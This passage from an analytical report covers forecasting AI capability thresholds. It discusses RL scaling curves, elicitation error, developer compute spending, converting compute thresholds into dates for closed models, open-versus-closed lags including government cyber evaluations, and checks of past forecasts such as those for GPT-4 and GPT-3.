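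Size still helped. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Other developers report straight lines instead of S-curves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes gains proportional to the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same for a closed model, with smooth improvement on tasks outside the training set. These findings are compatible with an S-curve because its middle is nearly straight, but they don't show where the ceiling is.

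Cheng and colleagues compared the two shapes. Over the first 200 steps, they were often almost indistinguishable, with R² above 0.99 on average. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a Qwen3 model trained on mathematics kept to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off.

| Study | Extrapolation in reinforcement-learning compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
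| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours | Close match on problems like those in training |
| Khatri and colleagues, mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours | Close match on problems like those in training |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Nearly twofold | Reliable in mathematics, less so in programming and planning |

These extrapolations are two- to threefold, and the researchers could observe the start of each run, which a forecaster of closed systems cannot do.

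Reinforcement learning also has no single scale that applies to every ability. Microsoft AI trained separate specialists for science and mathematics, for programming and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one model. The total amount of reinforcement learning is therefore a poor indicator of how much went into any one skill.

### Longer reasoning, tools and elicitation

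When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published charts of AIME accuracy against compute. The compute axes had no numbers, but they covered about two orders of magnitude. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in inference compute therefore raised the logit of accuracy by about 1.4, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it by about 0.7.

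If Heron's repair scores rose with thinking time in the same way, the models' ranking would depend on the token limit. Each token costs about a sixteenth as much to generate with the 8-billion-parameter model as with the 128-billion-parameter one. For the same money, the smaller model could therefore generate 16 times as many tokens, which would raise its score by 1.7 logits, from 18% to about 54%, compared with the largest model's 41%. Small models may gain less from long reasoning than o1 did, but a size threshold means little unless the forecaster also states the token limit.

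The number of tokens is an imperfect measure too. During training, Meta penalises its model for long thinking. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to improve further. Meta also runs several agents in parallel on hard problems, which gives better results in a similar time.

Elicitation error is the gap between the score a tester obtains and the best score the same model could reach with better prompts, tools and more inference compute. If the gap in logits is the same at every size, the whole curve is too low, and testing one model with good elicitation is enough to correct it. If the gap is larger for larger models, the slope is also too shallow. Suppose a plain prompt does not lower the smallest Heron model's score but lowers the largest model's by 0.5 logits, with the loss growing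 steadily in between. With proper elicitation, the line would reach 80% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.6 × 10²⁶, which is 16 months earlier.

Testers can reduce this error by running every model at several token limits and with the agent software that closed systems use. They should also record how many answers the limit cuts off, because a truncated answer usually counts as wrong. Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast the performance of software agents, report separate results for low and high elicitation. Using the 98% boundary also helps, because it relies on the best of many people's attempts to improve each base model. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the testing budget by choosing models spread across the range of compute.

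### What developers spend

Public figures on post-training are incomplete and mostly old. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pre-training.

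Adding reinforcement learning compute to a sweep's compute axis would not correct its predictions. If reinforcement learning adds 3.75% to a model's compute, the model moves 0.016 orders of magnitude along the axis, and Heron's line predicts a gain of less than half a percentage point. But DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from about 16% to over 70%.

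*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers of open models. Its figures for final runs combine pre-training and post-training.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
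| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. This work makes later models better, but it isn't counted on any scale axis. GPU-hours are also a poor guide to FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a processor's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning uses 20% or less because much of its time goes to generating text.

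Closed developers also pay for reinforcement-learning environments, sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year. That is seven times MiniMax's entire spending on research and development compute in the table. An open model family that matched a closed system in size and training compute could still have been trained on far fewer tasks.

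### Why size thresholds for reasoning expire sooner

Knowledge scores have stayed more dependent on model size over time than mathematics scores have. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second statistical model in which the logit of the attainable score depends on parameter count and release date. The table gives their estimates for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of their data.

| Benchmark | Attainable at the start | Attainable at the end | Change in logits |
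|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |

By the end of the period studied, a 13-billion-parameter model could come close to the top score in mathematics but was still far below it on MMLU-Pro. If the logarithm in the formula is natural, ten times as many parameters would add about 5 percentage points on MATH Level 5 and 24 on MMLU-Pro. On an older version of the leaderboard, more pre-training still clearly raised the best scores in the later periods on only one of six benchmarks, MMLU.

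Post-training doesn't explain the whole rise in mathematics scores. The comparison holds parameters fixed, but developers greatly increased the number of training tokens, so Qwen3-14B took about 19 times as much pre-training compute as Llama 2 13B. Among the newly tested models, the MATH boundary moved mainly at the high-compute end, which also suggests that pre-training contributed. Memorisation may account for some of the rise too, since some Qwen2.5 models had memorised MATH problems. The starting figures are rough, since the fit implausibly gives size no effect on MMLU-Pro at that date.

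The difference between the benchmarks nevertheless makes sense. A model without search has to store facts in its parameters, and practice at solving problems adds few new facts. Models do get better at reasoning and agent work with practice, and developers can generate practice tasks wherever a program can check the result. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depended mainly on parameter count, but they published in 2024, before most open families had reasoning versions.

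If better post-training and elicitation add g logits a year, and each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds s logits, the compute threshold for a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(g/s) a year. With Heron's slope and a gain of only half a logit a year, the threshold falls 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold in two years. Thresholds on knowledge benchmarks also fall, as the MMLU-Pro figures show, but more slowly.

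### Giving every size the same post-training

A researcher can answer much of this criticism by starting from base models and giving each size the same reinforcement learning. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. With L as the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, N as its size and C as reinforcement-learning compute, they fitted

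log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

The learning efficiency k rises with model size but approaches a limit. Curves fitted on models up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Efficiency gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters, and at first the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter model for the same compute.

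The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with R² above 0.99. But the largest Llama reached about 50%, and the largest Qwen about 59%. On Heron's line, that difference corresponds to 2.4 times as much compute, or more than seven months. Giving models the same post-training therefore removes one source of variation but not the differences in pre-training data.

Post-training small models is affordable. *Glasseek* (2026) lists about 1,776 GPU-hours for the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model into a search agent. If GPU-hours rise in proportion to parameters, training all six dense Qwen3 models this way would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at $2 an hour. Chaudhary and colleagues needed only 30 hours to test 15 models, roughly 400 times less. For the largest open models, post-training costs too much for most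 academic groups. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), a single training step of DeepSeek-V3.2 took 427 processor-hours on 512 processors.

Using one recipe for every size may also put some sizes at a disadvantage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model six passes through the fine-tuning data, while 3- and 7-billion-parameter models got four, because the smallest started with less settled predictions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports running each stage of post-training several times to find good settings for its base model. Testing four learning rates for one fine-tuning stage took about 37,000 GPU-hours, three times the estimate for the whole Qwen3 sweep.

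The token limit used in training also affects how much a model gains from inference compute. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers trained small models with limits between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens and gave no reward for truncated answers. The models became more accurate within the limit but gained less from longer thinking. A researcher who sets a low limit to save money may therefore remove the model's ability to benefit from inference compute as closed systems do.

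Even a well-tuned sweep covers only the skills it trains. Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer from mathematics to programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on identical mathematics data, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. To forecast program repair, the Heron researcher would have to train every size on program repair and assume that the closed model's developer trains on it too.

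The result is most useful as an upper limit on the pre-training scale required. If a Heron model repairs 80% of programs after a few thousand GPU-hours of practice, a closed developer with more tasks, longer reasoning and better tools should need no more pre-training than that model had. A closed system may still succeed at the same scale even if every Heron model fails.

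## Turning a scale into a date for closed systems

A sweep estimates how much compute the open family would need to reach the threshold. To turn that into a date, a forecaster has to know how much compute the largest closed training runs use, how fast that amount grows, and how much capability closed developers get from each operation. The time until the crossing, in years, is

t = log(C* / (e × C₀)) / log(g × h)

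C* is the threshold and C₀ is the training compute of the largest closed run today. One closed operation is currently worth e of the open family's operations. Closed training compute grows by a factor of g each year, and e grows by a factor of h. The original Heron forecast of March 2028 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for C₀ and 4 for g. It also set e and h to 1, which assumes that closed developers' methods are no better than Heron's and never improve.

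### How much compute closed models use

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a table of models with each compute estimate labelled confident, likely or speculative. Most of the recent closed models have no estimate. The table also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. ECI assigns every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in capability minus difficulty. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

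| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Grade of estimate | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 (122–134) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 133 (130–138) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 (140–148) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 (146–158) |
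| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 (145–155) |

Compute is a poor guide to capability when comparing models from different developers and years. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. It also scored about the same as Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, Grok 4 would have used more than eight times Kimi's compute for about the same score. The largest training run also doesn't necessarily produce the best model, since GPT-5 scored at least as well as Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

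Any C₀ from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore defensible. The lower figure is about GPT-4's level and is below McCandlish's ceiling for most 2026 Claude models. The upper figure is Grok 4's. The estimate also depends on whether it counts reinforcement learning, which xAI says roughly doubles Grok 4's total.

### Inferring a closed model's size

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's compute from its size. Price and speed give some clues to size, because larger models cost more to run, but price and speed also depend on hardware and profit margins. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* estimates size from how much a model has memorised of texts such as the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Almost every large training collection contains many copies of these texts, and larger models memorise more of them.

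The method takes fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and asks the model for the next word. Its accuracy on four obscure recent works provides a baseline for how well it guesses words it has not memorised. The accuracies for each text and fragment length, with and without the baseline subtracted, form a profile of 444 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to one number, z. Across 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size in billions was close to 41.18 × e^(0.62z), with an R² of 0.95. When the researcher left out each model in turn, the formula predicted that model's size to within a factor of two.

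The formula can't give the size of a mixture-of-experts model, because such a model behaves like a dense model with fewer parameters. Halving the formula's estimate gives a lower bound. A second test compares the model with dense models of known size, text by text. If it does significantly better than a 405-billion-parameter dense model, for instance, it is probably larger than that. The reported bound is the higher of the two.

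On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size but ranged from 11% to 86% of it, so there is no standard factor for estimating true size from the bound.

| Model | Lower bound (parameters) | True size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | Undisclosed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion | Undisclosed |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | Undisclosed |
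| Kimi K2.5 | 405 billion | 1 trillion |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 111 billion | 1 trillion |

The repeated figure of 405 billion parameters is the size of the largest dense open model available for comparison. MiMo V2 Pro has a trillion parameters and the same low bound as GPT-5.4, so the bound does not show that GPT-5.4 is a small model.

A size bound constrains training compute even less, because compute depends on active parameters and training tokens. If Claude Opus 4.6 had exactly 433 billion parameters and Anthropic trained it on 15 trillion tokens, training would have taken 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a dense model but only 1.9 × 10²⁴ for a mixture-of-experts model with 5% of its parameters active, a typical share among recent open models. The real token count is unknown, and the model may be much larger.

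### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The growth rate in Epoch AI's estimates depends heavily on which models a forecaster compares. The compute used in the largest training run grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, close to the fourfold growth in the Heron example, but the training compute of OpenAI's flagship grew only 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both rates rest on a speculative estimate.

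The supply of chips provides an indirect check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than this only temporarily, if developers devote a larger share of their chips to the biggest run. A range of 1.6 to 6 for g covers all these figures.

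Efficiency is harder to estimate. A forecaster can look for a later model that matches an earlier one with less compute. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 123 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122. Gemma used a tenth of the compute and came out 15 months after GPT-4's launch, which implies a sixfold gain a year. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Scout, which came out less than nine months later, gives a 24-fold gain a year. Such pairs exaggerate the general rate because the forecaster picks them for the later model's low compute. Some of the gain may also come from distillation.

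The alternative is to hold compute roughly constant and measure how the score changes. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, ECI rose by 15 points in 13 months while compute rose 1.8-fold. From the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest, ECI rose by less than 10 points while compute rose 32-fold, by Epoch AI's figures. At that rate, a 15-point gain would have taken hundreds of times as much compute. Much of the rise between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 probably came from the shift to reasoning models, since DeepSeek-V3 was not one. A forecaster can't assume a similar improvement will happen every year, but can't rule out another one either.

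A moderate assumption is that h is about 3, which follows from half a logit of improvement a year on Heron's line. Values between 1 and 6 are easy to defend.

### One conversion, with its errors

With h at 3 and the other inputs unchanged, closed developers' effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Heron's threshold is 5.2 times the largest closed run, so

t = log(5.2) / log(12) = 0.66 years,

which puts the crossing at the end of August 2027, about six months earlier than the forecast without efficiency gains. The table changes one input at a time. The range for the threshold is the 95% interval from Heron's four points, and the range for e assumes that the forecaster could be wrong by a factor of five either way. That is modest next to the 86-fold difference between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.

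| Input | Central value | Range, earliest date first | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, C* (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 5.3 × 10²⁷ | December 2026 to November 2028 |
| Largest closed run, C₀ (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵ | September 2026 to January 2028 |
| Current efficiency, e | 1 | 5 to 0.2 | January 2027 to April 2028 |
| Compute growth, g | 4 | 6 to 1.6 | July 2027 to January 2028 |
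| Efficiency growth, h | 3 | 6 to 1 | July 2027 to March 2028 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than their sum. Combining the errors in the first three rows by taking the square root of the sum of their squares in log compute gives a range from about May 2026 to February 2029. If effective compute grows only fourfold a year, the late end moves to September 2030.

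Part of that range lies in the past, and the forecaster can check that part by running the repair test on current closed systems. If they all fail, no released system has crossed the threshold yet. This check will often narrow the range more than a better estimate of training compute would.

The growth rates matter less than the other inputs here because the threshold is so close. If the threshold were a thousand times the size of the largest closed run, the difference between fourfold and twelvefold annual growth would move the date by more than two years.

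Pimpale and colleagues avoided most of these inputs by extrapolating from release dates, which had also predicted better than compute in their backtest.

### Measuring the lag between open and closed models

A forecaster can also work without compute by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated ECI each time. An open model counted as matching a closed one if its ECI was higher in at least 5% of the samples.

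The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch AI had required the open model's central estimate to be higher. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which ran from January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

Kimi K2.6 shows how much the rule matters. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by central estimates Kimi was more than five months behind. But the models' intervals, 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, overlap so much that the 5% rule could treat them as equal.

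Another way to measure the lag is to set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and time how long open models take to cross each one after a closed model has. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. A 2026 analysis that applied this method to 17 benchmarks found lags of roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

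Government testers have concentrated on cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks in simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of ECI built from cybersecurity tests.

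| Source | Test | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months for the best open model |
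| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber version of ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched the open model's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had announced Kimi on 23 October and planned to release the weights on 4 November. The lag was 52 days at the announcement, 64 when the weights came out and 93 by 3 December. Epoch AI's daily average includes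 the waiting time between open releases, so it will usually be longer than the lag on release day.

The lag also depends on which open model is the latest. Raschka found release-day lags of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Faulty hosting may also explain part of the difference, because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions secret. The analysis of 17 benchmarks also lists private tests that some closed developers may have had access to.

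The lag on a single test can be much longer than the average. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that after 11 months no open model had matched o1's results on *WeirdML*, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On AISI's longest published test, a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. On the narrow tasks, V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of those tests and can't tell whether models get stuck because they lack hacking skill or planning ability.

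A model can also be close to the frontier in general but far behind on one skill. Kimi K3's release-day lag of 95 days comes from a general index. When the British and American governments tested its exploit skills, it scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Two government assessments of the open model GLM-5.2 are compatible, although they sound contradictory. AISI looked for older models that GLM-5.2 could match and put it four to seven months behind the frontier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with the best current models. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at cyberattacks at release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American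 models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, so a model a few months behind could be far less capable.

For the same reason, a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the closed frontier gained about 1.1 ECI points a month. From then until November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, it gained about 2.2 a month. An 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of about seven months at the first rate and less than four at the second.

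The ECI scale also changes between versions. Epoch AI's October 2025 table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138 without extended reasoning and 142 with it, while the May 2026 table gives 147 for both. According to Bogaart and colleagues, a later switch to Bayesian statistics changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A forecaster should still take all scores from the same version.

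### What a lag can and cannot date

When open models reach a capability level, forecasters can estimate when closed systems reached it by subtracting the lag between them. Suppose the best open model first repairs 80% of Heron's programs in June 2028. If the lag is 4 to 10 months, closed systems probably reached that score between August 2027 and February 2028. This estimate is useful if nobody tested the closed systems at the time.

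It can also give a rough date for open models to reach a level that closed ones already have. AISI treats the time until then as a chance for defenders to prepare before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. But AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber version of ECI, close to GPT-5.5's 162 and Mythos Preview's 165. The closed frontier had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart add that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

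The lag between open and closed models can't by itself date a capability that neither has yet. A forecaster could predict when open models will reach it and subtract the four-month lag, but nearly all the uncertainty is in the prediction for open models. With a sweep and a good estimate of the closed frontier's compute, a forecaster can at least try to predict when the capability will appear.

Extrapolating the lag is risky too. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the gap on an Artificial Analysis index to predict when an open model would reach the frontier. On the predicted day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

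### Models that developers have not released

Every lag in the table starts from a closed model that outsiders could test. Epoch AI points out that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the lag may be too low.

The delay between building a closed model and releasing it can be as long as the lag between closed and open models. Epoch AI's table dates OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024, when the company announced its results, but the version customers could use came out on 16 April 2025. An open model that matched o3 four months after that release would have been eight months behind the announcement, and OpenAI must have had the model before then. The delay can also be short. Mantell and Stewart report that Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the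 public on 13 October.

Open developers also have their models before they publish the weights, so release dates may not distort the internal gap between the two sides as much. But a forecaster who wants to know when a closed company will first have a dangerous ability needs the internal date. The release date can be months too late, and a model that the company never releases has no release date.

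## Past forecasts checked against outcomes

Developers have made the most accurate forecasts by predicting their own large model's performance from smaller versions of it, even when the large model used thousands of times as much compute. Outsiders have had to rely on published results and release dates. One group's forecasts for January 2026 missed by 6 to 23 percentage points, usually because the group expected too little progress.

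### Developers forecasting their own models

The best-known successful forecast was for GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictable scaling as a major goal of the project because extensive tuning isn't feasible on such a large training run. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave consistently across scales and used them for both the small models and GPT-4.

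Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on an internal codebase that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, which relates loss to compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the run. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's actual final loss.

It then predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The formula was

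−E[log(pass rate)] = α × C^(−k),

where E is the average over a set of problems. Suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the target's compute has a typical pass rate of 5%, and one with a thousandth has 13.5%. With natural logarithms, the left side falls from 3 to 2, or by a third. Three more tenfold increases in compute bring it to 0.59, which is a pass rate of 55%. But if the second model's measured rate had been 12%, the forecast would be 47%. An error of 1.5 points in a weak model becomes 8 points in the strong one.

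OpenAI limited such errors by using only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

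These predictions don't forecast GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%, because the average log pass rate doesn't determine the score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average log pass rate as two problems with 30% each, but the first pair gives a score of 50% and the second 30%. The predictions also omit the problems that matter most to someone watching for new abilities.

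OpenAI gives a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remains hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, based on its expected value. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad bet even if it wins. But in all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can easily learn to judge by the outcome instead. Scores on this task had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no forecast for the task, but anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

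Meta's forecast for Llama 3.1 405B extrapolated across a wider range of compute than the HumanEval forecast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes small models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, the largest of which used about 1/3,800 of the 405B model's compute. Meta used them to predict the 405B model's loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-curve. The predicted accuracy was slightly too low.

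The second step extrapolated much less far than the first because Meta fitted the S-curve to the Llama 2 models as well as the small ones, and the largest Llama 2 had used about 1/45 of the flagship's compute. Meta gives no figure for the error. When scores are high, as they are for leading models on this test (GPT-4 scored 96.3%), a small error in points can also correspond to a large error in compute. On a line as steep as Heron's, going from 94% to 96% takes 2.7 times the compute.

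ARC Challenge can be hard to predict, despite one good forecast. Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy along the training run of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. An exponential curve based on loss missed by 13 points, an S-curve based on loss missed by 7, and their own measure missed by 2. On the easier questions in ARC Easy, the exponential curve was almost exact and their measure missed by 5. A forecaster would have had no obvious way to know in advance which to use for each test.

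The published record probably makes developers' forecasts look more accurate than they are, since developers choose which ones to report. Meta reports a forecast for only one benchmark and doesn't say whether it finalized that forecast before training its flagship model. OpenAI did register its HumanEval predictions, and wrote that it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future large training runs.

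Outsiders can't repeat either exercise for a closed model, because they don't have small models trained with the same recipe. OpenAI's charts also show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't place another model family on the same axis.

### An outsider extrapolating from GPT-3

The closest early equivalent of an open-weight sweep used GPT-3. OpenAI never released the model's weights, but it published benchmark results for eight sizes. Finnveden (2020) used these results in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to estimate how much language models would improve with further scaling.

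OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the small ones were overtrained, as small models are in most open families today. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss instead of size, and used a published scaling law to convert loss into compute. Two published sets of constants for that law gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of two to five.

Finnveden rescaled each score so that guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1. He averaged the scores within 11 categories before averaging across them, because otherwise the ten arithmetic tests would have dominated the result. The average rose steadily, and the largest GPT-3 scored about what the trend in the smaller models suggested. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. He expected the lines to overestimate performance above 90% and the S-curves to underestimate performance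 somewhat.

Finnveden concluded that near-best scores would require at least 1,000 times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more compute had been enough, and thought that 100,000 to 1 million times more would more likely than not be enough. Better software might reduce the cost about tenfold.

In May 2023, Finnveden compared PaLM 2 and GPT-4 with the trend and found both roughly on it. The evidence was weak because GPT-4 had results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and Google had tested PaLM 2 with one example in the prompt instead of several.

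GPT-4's own scores also fit the forecast reasonably well. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. It scored close to the maximum on ARC Challenge (96.3%) and HellaSwag (95.3%), but well short of it on WinoGrande (87.5%) and DROP (80.9 out of 100), a reading test that requires arithmetic.

This is a good result for a forecast made more than two years earlier from a single family. But it predicted an average, and several categories didn't follow that average. Arithmetic and word unscrambling stayed flat at small sizes and then rose quickly. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, even the largest GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. Finnveden left all three out of the straight-line extrapolations. The forecast also gave no date for near-best scores, so its timing can't be checked.

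### A dated forecast of agent skills

Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past models, then published dated forecasts in February 2025. Each method used either scaled compute or release date as its input. Some predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either PC-1 (the first principal component of benchmark scores) or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

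They took 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and divided them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Only the best models so far counted towards the errors, which are in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From scaled compute | From release date |
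|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

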